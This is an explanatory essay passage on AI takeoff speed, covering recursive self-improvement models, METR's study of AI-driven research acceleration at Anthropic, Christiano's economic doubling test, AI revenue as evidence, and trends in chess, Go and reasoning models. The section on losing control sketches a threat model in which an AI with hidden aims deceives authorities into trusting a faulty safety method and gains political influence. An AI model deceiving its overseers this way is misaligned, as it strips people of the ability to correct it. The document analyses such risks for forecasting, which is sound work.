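AI may also be good at improving only some parts of its own software, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them need a thousand times less. The total falls by only about half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

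### Davidson's model of 2023

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a much more detailed model through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020 and estimated that automating the first 20% would add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

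He measured progress by the *effective compute* in the largest training run, which has three factors:

effective compute = quality of software × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In a simple version without help from AI, effective compute grew about tenfold every two years, so takeoff took eight years. A more careful account of investment raised this to twelve years. When he let AI speed up research on software and chips and raise economic output, takeoff time fell to five years.

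Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs, which gave a median of about three years. He adjusted the results by eye to get his own probabilities:

| Chance that takeoff is at least this fast | Model | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

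Davidson's own range is wider because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress near AGI, as well as delays in training and deploying AI. The model assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research and that developers reach AGI by scaling up existing approaches, so it can't be used to determine whether a jump will happen. It does show that even with smooth progress, AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in only a few years. Davidson also expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year.

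Later work has changed several of the model's assumptions. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubled about once a year, while Cunningham and colleagues assume that it triples and cite estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year. Davidson also multiplied software quality by computing power as if the two were independent. More recent evidence suggests that many new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would gain less from better ideas. Newer models also include training data, which Davidson left out.

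Cunningham and colleagues add a distinction between the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms and the broad skills that raise economic output. If AI excels only at the narrow ones, it could speed up its own improvement while most jobs stay the same. Davidson assumed that research would be somewhat easier to automate than other work, but his model doesn't allow the two kinds of skill to develop completely independently.

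### Measuring the loop

AI Impacts had asked for a quantitative model based on measured relationships, and Cunningham and colleagues tried to supply one. Their test for self-sustaining acceleration is equivalent to checking whether *r* × *s* exceeds 1. They estimate *r* as the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, so *r* is about 1.

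To estimate *s*, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score built from many AI tests. They calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. Surveyed Anthropic staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. If there was no gain at the start of that period, this comes to:

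ln(4) ÷ 16 = about 9% per point

On these figures, *r* × *s* is about 0.56, well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

The conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate the economists cite, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. If efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the threshold is about 42%. On this calculation, the loop could be past the threshold or far below it. Two of the economists say in their METR note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

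#### What the laboratories report

Anthropic said in 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the code its staff added to its products and systems. This is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, because writing code is only one part of research and may not be the part that limits its pace. How well AI chooses what to try next is a better measure. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025.

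OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed at whole research tasks. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models, and people still play a central part in the research.

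OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the people on their team. If a team's output were proportional to its size, agents would make up for that loss by making everyone who remained about 1.7 times as productive.

The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety tests. But Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no AI system disclosed by October set its own research agenda or designed its successor. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concluded from a review of published experiments that they do not yet show self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

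#### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from an 11-week investigation in which METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined its internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to stop further progress.

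*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would have made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

That is far less than the staff estimated. Those using the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may be exaggerating, or AI may save the most time on work that doesn't limit progress. Either way, self-reported productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on, is a poor measure of the strength of the feedback loop.

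Other researchers can't fully check METR's conclusions. Anthropic commissioned the study while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.

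Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the loop sustains itself. Research can double in speed because AI has taken over more of the steps, then slow down again as the remaining improvements get harder. Ruling this out would require knowing how fast progress would be if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips. The study is still a partial answer to AI Impacts' objection, because a loop that most people expected to be weak now seems to have a large effect at a leading laboratory.

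### A smooth loop seen from outside

The same investigation shows how gradual progress can look like a jump. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models show a continuing acceleration when the unreleased ones are included. Someone who looked only at the public models could mistakenly argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Even well-informed people had expected a smaller speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

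The model with *r* = 2 shows how large the difference between the two views can get. Suppose a company releases its latest system once a year. The level of the software is 1 at the start, 2 after one year, 5.8 after two and 68 after three. A customer who expected the same percentage gain in the third year as in the second would predict a level of about 17, and the actual level would be four times as high. The company's staff would have seen the software improve by 36% in the second-to-last month and 44% in the last.

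By AI Impacts' measure, the third release is less than two years ahead of the trend, so it wouldn't count as even a moderate discontinuity. But when the customer first sees the system, the company is already well on its way to the next one. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in early 2026 that the automation of AI research would have no single recognisable starting point and would happen almost entirely out of public view.

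A smooth loop can therefore look like a jump to outsiders, even without the hidden insights or sudden thresholds that Yudkowsky describes. The apparent jump would be larger if AI became good at research well before it became useful in most other jobs, since the public would see little change until those other abilities improved too. Governments and rival companies could be as surprised as customers, depending partly on how often laboratories disclose what their unreleased models can do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

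## Christiano's economic test for a slow takeoff

Christiano measured takeoff by world output because he considered it a good barometer of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. World economic growth is also visible to people outside a laboratory, unlike the laboratory's unreleased models.

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it does. He expected the same pattern at other lengths, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. AI Impacts takes "before" strictly in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), so the longer doubling has to finish before the shorter one starts.

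Doubling in *n* years takes average growth of 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year:

| Time to double | Average growth a year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the present rate) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano expected AI that was "merely very powerful" to raise economic growth to something like 50% a year before anything raised it to 100%. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years rather than months.

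A takeoff can fail this test even if growth rises in steps. Suppose the economy grows by 3%, 10%, 20% and 40% in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth. It grows by 90% over the first four years, so the takeoff narrowly counts as fast. If growth in the fourth year had been 50%, the total would have been 104% and the takeoff would have counted as slow.

### How a smooth curve does on the test

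Christiano says that every argument for a fast takeoff he examined is consistent with continuously accelerating, or hyperbolic, growth. A simple equation for such growth is:

d*Y*/d*t* = *a* × *Y*^(1 + *b*)

Here *Y* is world output, *a* sets the speed, and *b* sets how strongly growth accelerates. The growth rate is *a* × *Y*^*b*. The equation has the same form as the earlier one for AI research, with 1 + *b* in place of *r*, so growth speeds up whenever *b* is positive. Solving it gives:

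time to double = (1 − 2^(−*b*)) ÷ (*a* × *b* × *Y*^*b*)

time until output is infinite = 1 ÷ (*a* × *b* × *Y*^*b*)

Each time *Y* doubles, the doubling time is multiplied by 2^(−*b*). The doubling just before the first one-year doubling therefore takes 2^*b* years. The curve passes Christiano's test if this is no more than four years, that is, if *b* is at most 2.

| *b* | Each doubling compared with the last | Doubling just before the one-year doubling | Result | From the end of a four-year doubling to infinity |
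|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% as long | 1.4 years | slow | 9.7 years |
| 1 | 50% as long | 2 years | slow | 4 years |
| 2 | 25% as long | 4 years | just slow | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 13% as long | 8 years | fast | 7 months |

The invented curve for AI ability at the start, on which each doubling took half as long as the one before, has *b* = 1. An economy that followed the same kind of curve from today's growth rate would look like this:

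| Years until infinity | Output | Growth over the next year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 3% | 16.5 years |
| 8 | 4.1 | 14% | 4 years |
| 4 | 8.3 | 33% | 2 years |
| 2 | 16.5 | 100% | 1 year |

The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so this economy passes comfortably.

#### Estimates from history

The history of the world economy suggests that *b* is well below 2. The essay *hyperbolic takeoff* estimates an upper limit for *b* from the fact that growth hasn't exploded yet. If output was growing by 0.1% a year around the year 1, it should have become infinite after 1,000 ÷ *b* years. It hasn't, so *b* must be less than about 0.5, ignoring random variation. But this limit depends on a very uncertain growth rate. One reconstruction puts growth around the year 1 at 0.04%, which would allow *b* to be as high as 1.2.

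According to the same essay, a value that the researcher David Roodman fitted to historical world output is plausible. In its worked example, output takes about 70 days to double and eight months to become infinite, which implies that *b* is about 0.5.

Population data lead to a similar result. In figures Christiano cites, world population grew about 0.02% a year between 10,000 BC and 3000 BC, and 0.41% a year between 1700 and 1820. The growth rate rose about 23-fold while the typical population rose about a hundredfold, so *b* is roughly 0.7.

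If AI continued this historical acceleration, takeoff would be slow by a wide margin. But some people argue that the acceleration ended during the last century. If so, AI would have to start a new one, and we could infer little from the old value of *b* about how sharply the economy would shift from its current growth curve to the new one.

*Hyperbolic takeoff* models this turn by letting the exponent rise gradually as AI takes over more tasks. In its simulations, growth in the year before the explosion is typically between 30% and 70%. It gives a 75% chance that output doubles in eight years before it doubles in two, but only a 50% chance that it doubles in four before it doubles in one. Both tests would give the same result on a curve with a fixed *b*, but here they differ because a rising exponent shortens the later doublings more than the earlier ones. *Hyperbolic takeoff* calls its simulations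 very imprecise, and they depend on assumptions about how quickly the exponent rises, which nobody has measured.

### Precedents, and Christiano's probabilities

Christiano chose the ratio of four to one partly because he thought that no plausible historical growth had been abrupt enough to fail the test. AI Impacts found two apparent failures. World output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around when agriculture began, without having previously doubled within 24,000 years.

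The data for these periods are poor. Most of the early figures combine population estimates with an assumption that income per person hardly changed. For the older case, AI Impacts had to infer the earlier growth rate. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, so at that pace the $1.8 billion of growth needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. Christiano accepted that he had probably been wrong about precedents, though he expects future revisions of the data to make these accelerations look gentler.

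Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a takeoff that fails the test, and perhaps 10% to 20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines. When a critic called him too confident, he replied that he gave similar probabilities to several other strange futures, such as one with no explosion in growth. He doubted he could give each of them much more without running out of probability.

In a comment on the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano later raised his probability of failing the test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but said that almost all of it was now in worlds close to the boundary. His probability of a truly abrupt takeoff had continued to fall and was below 10%, which moved him further from Yudkowsky's view.

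#### Why the result could be close

According to the post, AI can improve steadily and still have little effect on total output until late, because its share of the economy starts out so small. Christiano answered with a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is the sum of what AI and people produce.

If people's output grows by 3% a year and AI's output triples every year, total output first doubles in a single year when AI starts that year producing about as much as people do. Four years before that year began, AI produced almost nothing, so AI's growth roughly doubles the total over those four years, and the growth in people's output brings the total to more than double.

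| Yearly growth in AI's output | Growth in total output over the four years before the one-year doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3.1 times | slow |
| 3 times | 2.2 times | slow |
| 4 times | 1.7 times | fast |

The dividing line is AI's output growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Christiano rounds this to three, and when he wrote the comment he thought the output was growing faster than that.

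He expected several things to slow the takeoff. The most important is that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each can produce alone. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that one such effect, AI being better at short tasks than long ones, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter thought people would add so little to advanced AI that the benefit of combining them could be ignored. The disagreement matters because, in the model, a modest change in AI's growth rate changes whether takeoff counts as slow.

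### Output as a measure

The result also depends on how economists measure output. Suppose half the cost of a fixed basket of goods goes on goods that AI can make cheaper. If AI makes those goods ten times cheaper, the world can afford 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes them 10,000 times cheaper, the world can afford only twice as many. The second change is far bigger, but it raises measured output only slightly more.

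Christiano accepted that takeoff could easily be slow by some measures of output and fast by others, depending largely on how they value AI's work on improving AI. He suggested imagining alien accountants who value everything on Earth by its future benefits, and thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely by their measure. But nobody publishes such accounts, so this version of the test loses the main advantage of using output, which is that statisticians already measure it.

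#### Losing control before growth speeds up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who carried out AI Impacts' historical check, objects that economic output is a poor guide to what matters. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. An AI might need different skills to bring this about than to speed up the economy, and either effect would take time. He sees no reason why the point of no return should coincide with the economic speedup.

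AI might need less to gain political influence than to transform the economy. Replacing workers around the world requires AI that is cheaper than they are, plus years of building factories. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run might be enough to direct a political faction. An AI with hidden aims might not have to seize power. If its developers had used a faulty safety method, it would only have to persuade the authorities that the method had worked, and some respected experts would probably already be saying so. Economic growth could also stay low because rival powers kept their best AI for themselves.

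Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled much of the world's shipping. World economic growth did not clearly speed up until around 1850.

Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, then by 0.39% a year until 1700. Even 0.14% was very fast for such a long period. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, compared with about 50-fold in the standard estimates. Kokotajlo agreed that the example supported him less than he had thought, and that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output.

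Kokotajlo's main argument doesn't depend on the example. He would call a takeoff slow to the extent that smaller failures give warning, people are alarmed, several projects have a variety of advanced systems, and the world has already become strange. These conditions are a better guide to whether people could respond, but observers could disagree for years about whether they had been met. Christiano's test is easier to apply, so it is useful for settling forecasts even if Kokotajlo is right that nobody should base plans on it.

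#### Ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky expects a takeoff to fail the test completely. In his main scenario, output grows at about its usual rate until an AI kills everyone. If an AI that consumes the solar system within days counts as doubling world output, he is confident that no four-year doubling will come before it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the rules and bureaucracy that hold back weak AI also keep economic output on its trend. Governments could already raise output a great deal by opening borders and allowing more housing, but they don't. He sketched only one way output could double in four years, in which an AI persuaded voters on social media to accept both policies. Even then, he said, everyone would die. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse new factories, solar panels, robots and mines.

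Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe. Christiano thought such growth very likely, but Yudkowsky could win the bet only if the world ended. They later made forecasts about AI performance at the mathematics olympiad, which would be settled much sooner.

### Why "slow" misleads

Christiano's slow takeoff would still be fast by most people's standards. He has described it as resembling the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. On the smooth curve with *b* = 2, which barely passes the test, output would become infinite only 16 months after the four-year doubling ended.

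Some researchers prefer to speak of "smooth" and "sharp" takeoffs, but one researcher pointed out that a smooth takeoff can still be short. Suppose developers reach superintelligence just by training larger models, and the first AI to transform the economy needs about a third as much computing power as superintelligence does. If the largest training runs triple in size every year, the two systems will arrive about a year apart, with no break in any trend. The researcher suggested describing takeoffs by how long they last, from the first AI that could transform the world to the first that is far better than people at nearly everything. This would be clearer than "slow" because readers would know which two events to measure between.

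### AI revenue as evidence

The test can't be resolved until growth is already extraordinary. Christiano later proposed an earlier indicator, the revenue of large, general AI systems. On the slow view, this revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, whereas on the fast view takeoff should come before revenue gets that high.

He supposed that the fast view puts the stopping point anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with an equal chance for each tenfold step. There are six such steps. If revenue has reached *R* dollars without a takeoff, then:

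chance of this on the fast view = (13 − log₁₀ *R*) ÷ 6

Reaching a given level of revenue is nearly certain on the slow view, so when it happens, the odds of a slow takeoff should be divided by its chance on the fast view. Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023. That is two of the six steps and has a chance of two thirds on the fast view, so the odds of a slow takeoff should rise by half. At $100 billion, the odds would be three times their starting value.

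Revenue has since grown faster than he expected. In his comment, he thought it was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to its stock market filing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts the company's annual run rate at about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. A run rate assumes that recent sales will continue for a year, so the $81 billion is not confirmed annual revenue.

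The table applies Christiano's formula to these figures, starting from his original 30% for a fast takeoff:

| Revenue | Status | Odds of a slow takeoff multiplied by | 30% for a fast takeoff becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Christiano's guess for 2023 | 1.5 | 22% |
| $33.2 billion | Anthropic's filing, nine months of 2026 | 2.4 | 15% |
| $81 billion | Anthropic's run rate, unconfirmed as annual revenue | 2.9 | 13% |
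| $1 trillion | hypothetical | 6 | 7% |

The unconfirmed figure makes little difference because the formula counts tenfold steps. If anything, leaving out every other AI company makes the update too small.

#### Whether the fast view predicts anything about revenue

A commenter who expects a fast takeoff rejected the calculation. He thinks today's language models will probably level off as assistants to skilled people, and that AGI will need something they lack. On this view, how much the models earn in the meantime is a separate question. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict how quickly a radioactive material decays. He argued that it would be wrong to treat the law as predicting every decay rate equally, and then count it against the law when one of those rates turns out to be false.

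Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect earlier AI not to transform the world, and so must expect its revenue to stop growing at some point. If revenues of $10 billion and $100 billion are no evidence against a fast takeoff, people who expect one must put all their probability on growth stopping in the last few steps. He asked what could justify that.

The commenter had a partial answer. Translation is a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s, so no reasonable person would have expected AI's revenue to stop below $1 billion. This is a good objection to the bottom of Christiano's range. If the range starts at $10 billion instead of $10 million, Anthropic's $81 billion multiplies the odds by only 1.4, which lowers 30% to 23%. If it starts at $100 billion, the same revenue is no evidence. Yudkowsky could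 reasonably claim a range like that, because he told Christiano in 2021 that AI companions might become a hundred-billion-dollar industry before AGI.

Christiano is right that high enough AI revenue would rule out the fast view, but most of the evidence he describes would come only once revenue reached the trillions of dollars. He acknowledged this possibility, and said that, strictly speaking, the slow view could still prove wrong until AI earned about $100 trillion a year.

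#### The growth rate points the other way

In Christiano's model, the growth of AI's output matters as well as its level. Observer reports that Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier, far above the threefold growth that divides slow takeoffs from fast ones. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts revenue for that quarter at $17 billion and reports that growth slowed during it. If the revenue run rate kept rising at October's pace, it would still grow nearly fivefold in a year.

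One company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, so AI's total output may be growing more slowly than that company's revenue. Growth also usually slows as an industry gets larger. If revenue tripled every year from $81 billion, it would reach $10 trillion in a little over four years; if it grew fivefold every year, it would take three. The model's dividing line applies to the years just before AI's output matches people's, so the growth rate then will matter far more than the rate in 2026.

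## Whether AI's own trends have been smooth

Christiano and AI Impacts argued mainly from other technologies, but AI's own history is also evidence. Two of the 38 trends in AI Impacts' historical study come from AI, one from chess and one from image recognition, and neither contains a discontinuity of ten years. The image recognition series is very short, and most of the useful evidence about AI has appeared since 2018.

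### Chess and image recognition

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs from thousands of games they play against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best program's rating rose in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, during this steady rise.

The rating rose clearly above the trend line only once in 34 years of data, in 2008, when it was about four years ahead (AI Impacts' older estimate was slightly more than five). A new program, Rybka 3, overtook the previous leader at the same time as the association moved some programs to a faster computer. Two other rating lists, which kept their old hardware, also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, but by less. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at the time, which is roughly how much larger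 that list's jump was than the others'. Part of the 2008 jump therefore came from the faster computer.

The image recognition series covers just three years. In the ImageNet competition, the best program of 2010 mislabelled 28.2% of images and the best of 2011 about 25.8%. In 2012, AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this result three years ahead of the trend in the error rate itself, four years ahead on a logarithmic scale, and six years ahead when progress is measured as one divided by the error rate. AI Impacts prefers the last two scales because cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%.

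The past rate in all three calculations is based on the 2.4-point difference between the 2010 and 2011 winners. If the 2011 winner had been one point worse, the calculations would give about six, nine and twelve years, and the last would count as a moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts' finding is therefore weak evidence that image recognition progressed smoothly.

Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* takes the opposite view of the same period. It plots individual entries and points out that only one or two used deep learning in 2012, but these did so much better than the older methods that almost everyone switched within a year. Both views can be right, because the field changed its methods abruptly while its best score was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend.

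### Go and AlphaZero

Go is a better candidate for a jump. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. In the paper announcing the result, DeepMind rated the single-machine version of AlphaGo at 2,890 and Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program, at 1,929. A player with that lead should win more than 99% of games.

Hardware probably explains little of that lead. DeepMind also ran AlphaGo on 176 graphics chips instead of 8, which added 250 points, or about 56 for each doubling. At that rate, closing a gap of 961 points with hardware alone would take about 17 doublings, or more than 100,000 times as many chips. This estimate covers only the hardware used during play. Training the networks also took a lot of computing power, far more than earlier Go programmers had used.

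The leading Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen were each largely the work of one programmer, whereas AlphaGo had Google's funding and its paper had 20 authors. This supports Christiano's explanation that AlphaGo could improve so much because so few people had been trying to build strong Go programs. A weaker version also preceded AlphaGo, though only by about a year. In 2014 researchers trained a network to predict experts' moves, and it beat the older program GNU Go in 97% of games without looking ahead.

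AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, shows how a method can change suddenly without much change in the record of performance. It learned chess by playing itself, starting from only the rules, and overtook the leading program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. Those four hours involved a lot of computation, because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the practice games.

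In its first match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, a lead of about 100 rating points. Critics complained that Stockfish had played with poor settings. In a later match of 1,000 games under better conditions, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, a lead of about 52 points. Chess programs had gained an average of about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, so these leads equal roughly two years and one year of progress. After decades of work on chess programs, even a radically new approach improved only slightly on the best existing program. Christiano's argument predicts this for a crowded field, although about half of the apparent lead disappeared when the test conditions changed.

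### Steady training and sudden success

Game ratings measure relative strength on a continuous scale. Most tests of language models instead count correct answers, which can make smooth improvement look abrupt.

While they train a language model, developers track its *loss*. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The loss usually falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power. The loss on each step also determines success on tasks like the ten-part one described earlier, where a single mistake means failure. For *n* independent and equally hard steps:

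chance of completing the task = e^(−*n* × loss per step)

The table shows a model whose accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%.

| Accuracy on each step | Loss per step | Ten-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 83% | 0.19 | 16% | 0.01% |
| 86% | 0.15 | 22% | 0.05% |
| 89% | 0.12 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 92% | 0.08 | 43% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% | 7.7% |

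The loss falls by almost the same amount from each row to the next. From the first row to the last, success on the ten-step task rises more than fivefold, and success on the fifty-step task more than 5,000-fold. A test with 200 fifty-step questions would probably record no successes in any of the first four rows and about 15 in the last. Someone who saw only those results would think the model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

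### The papers on emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether AI's own trends have been smooth. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on adding three-digit numbers, but the score rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Wei and colleagues noted that the loss, which measures a model's prediction error, can improve steadily while the score on a task stays flat.

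Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they instead counted how many digits a model would have to change to correct its answer, the scores of the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also asked many more questions and found that small models were right slightly more often than chance, which the earlier tests had been too short to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only for an exact match.

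Wei replied that people often care about the exact answer, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless. This is a fair point, but it doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that a smooth quantity usually lay behind the jump. It means that users may not benefit from the gradual improvement until late. The smooth quantity also helps forecasters only if they know which one to track. A developer could have used the table above to predict success on fifty-step tasks, but only after learning the model's accuracy on each step and the number of steps in a typical task.

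A more recent example is the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete paid online freelance projects by itself, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Much of the rise came from Claude Fable 5, which completed 16.1% of projects. Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, completed 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%.

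If each project had ten equal steps, these success rates would mean an accuracy on each step of 69% in October 2025, then 76%, 78% and 83%. The near-doubling between the last two models would then need a gain of only about five percentage points per step. Real projects vary much more than this, and nobody has measured the steps, so the calculation shows only that a modest improvement in each step can produce a large rise in completed work.

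### The arrival of reasoning models

The strongest candidate for a jump in recent AI is the switch to *reasoning models*, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to apply AI Impacts' formula to them.

In a table by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, GPT-4 scores 126.19 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.00 in June 2024, 1.27 years later. The score of o1-preview is 135.77, and it came out 0.23 years after that. Therefore:

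past rate = (130.00 − 126.19) ÷ 1.27 = 3.0 points a year

size = (135.77 − 130.00) ÷ 3.0 − 0.23 = 1.7 years

With a score of 136.64, o1-mini was 2.0 years ahead. Both results depend heavily on the earlier trend.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models | 6 | 0.7 years | 0.9 years |
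| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 0.3 years | 0.4 years |

The jump is largest when measured against the slowest trend, which starts with GPT-4. GPT-4 was far ahead of other models, so later progress looks slow by comparison. The fastest trend covers less than four months. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year is steadier, but it includes models from after September 2024, so nobody could have used it to make a forecast at the time.

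The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.21 to 139.26, and that uncertainty alone means the 1.7 years could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.9. If GPT-4's true score was at the top of its interval, 130.06, there had been no progress by the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the formula gives no result.

Sempere's method for the *Great Eastern* measures how long a record stood, so it does not require a trend. The first non-reasoning model to match o1-mini was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 137.63 in February 2025. Reasoning models had therefore put the field about five and a half months ahead of where the older approach would have taken it.

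#### Why ten years is too high a bar

A jump of two years falls far short of the ten that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, but hardly any advance in AI could reach ten. At 15 points a year, close to the recent rate, a model would have to gain 150 points at once. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi gives a score of 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in November 2026, so the whole rise since GPT-4 is about 47 points, less than a third of the 150 needed.

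Even at the old rate of 3 points a year, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 161 to count as a discontinuity. No model scored that high until April 2026, nineteen months later. A system that only just qualified would therefore have skipped nineteen months of the fastest progress in the history of AI, which would have alarmed almost everyone.

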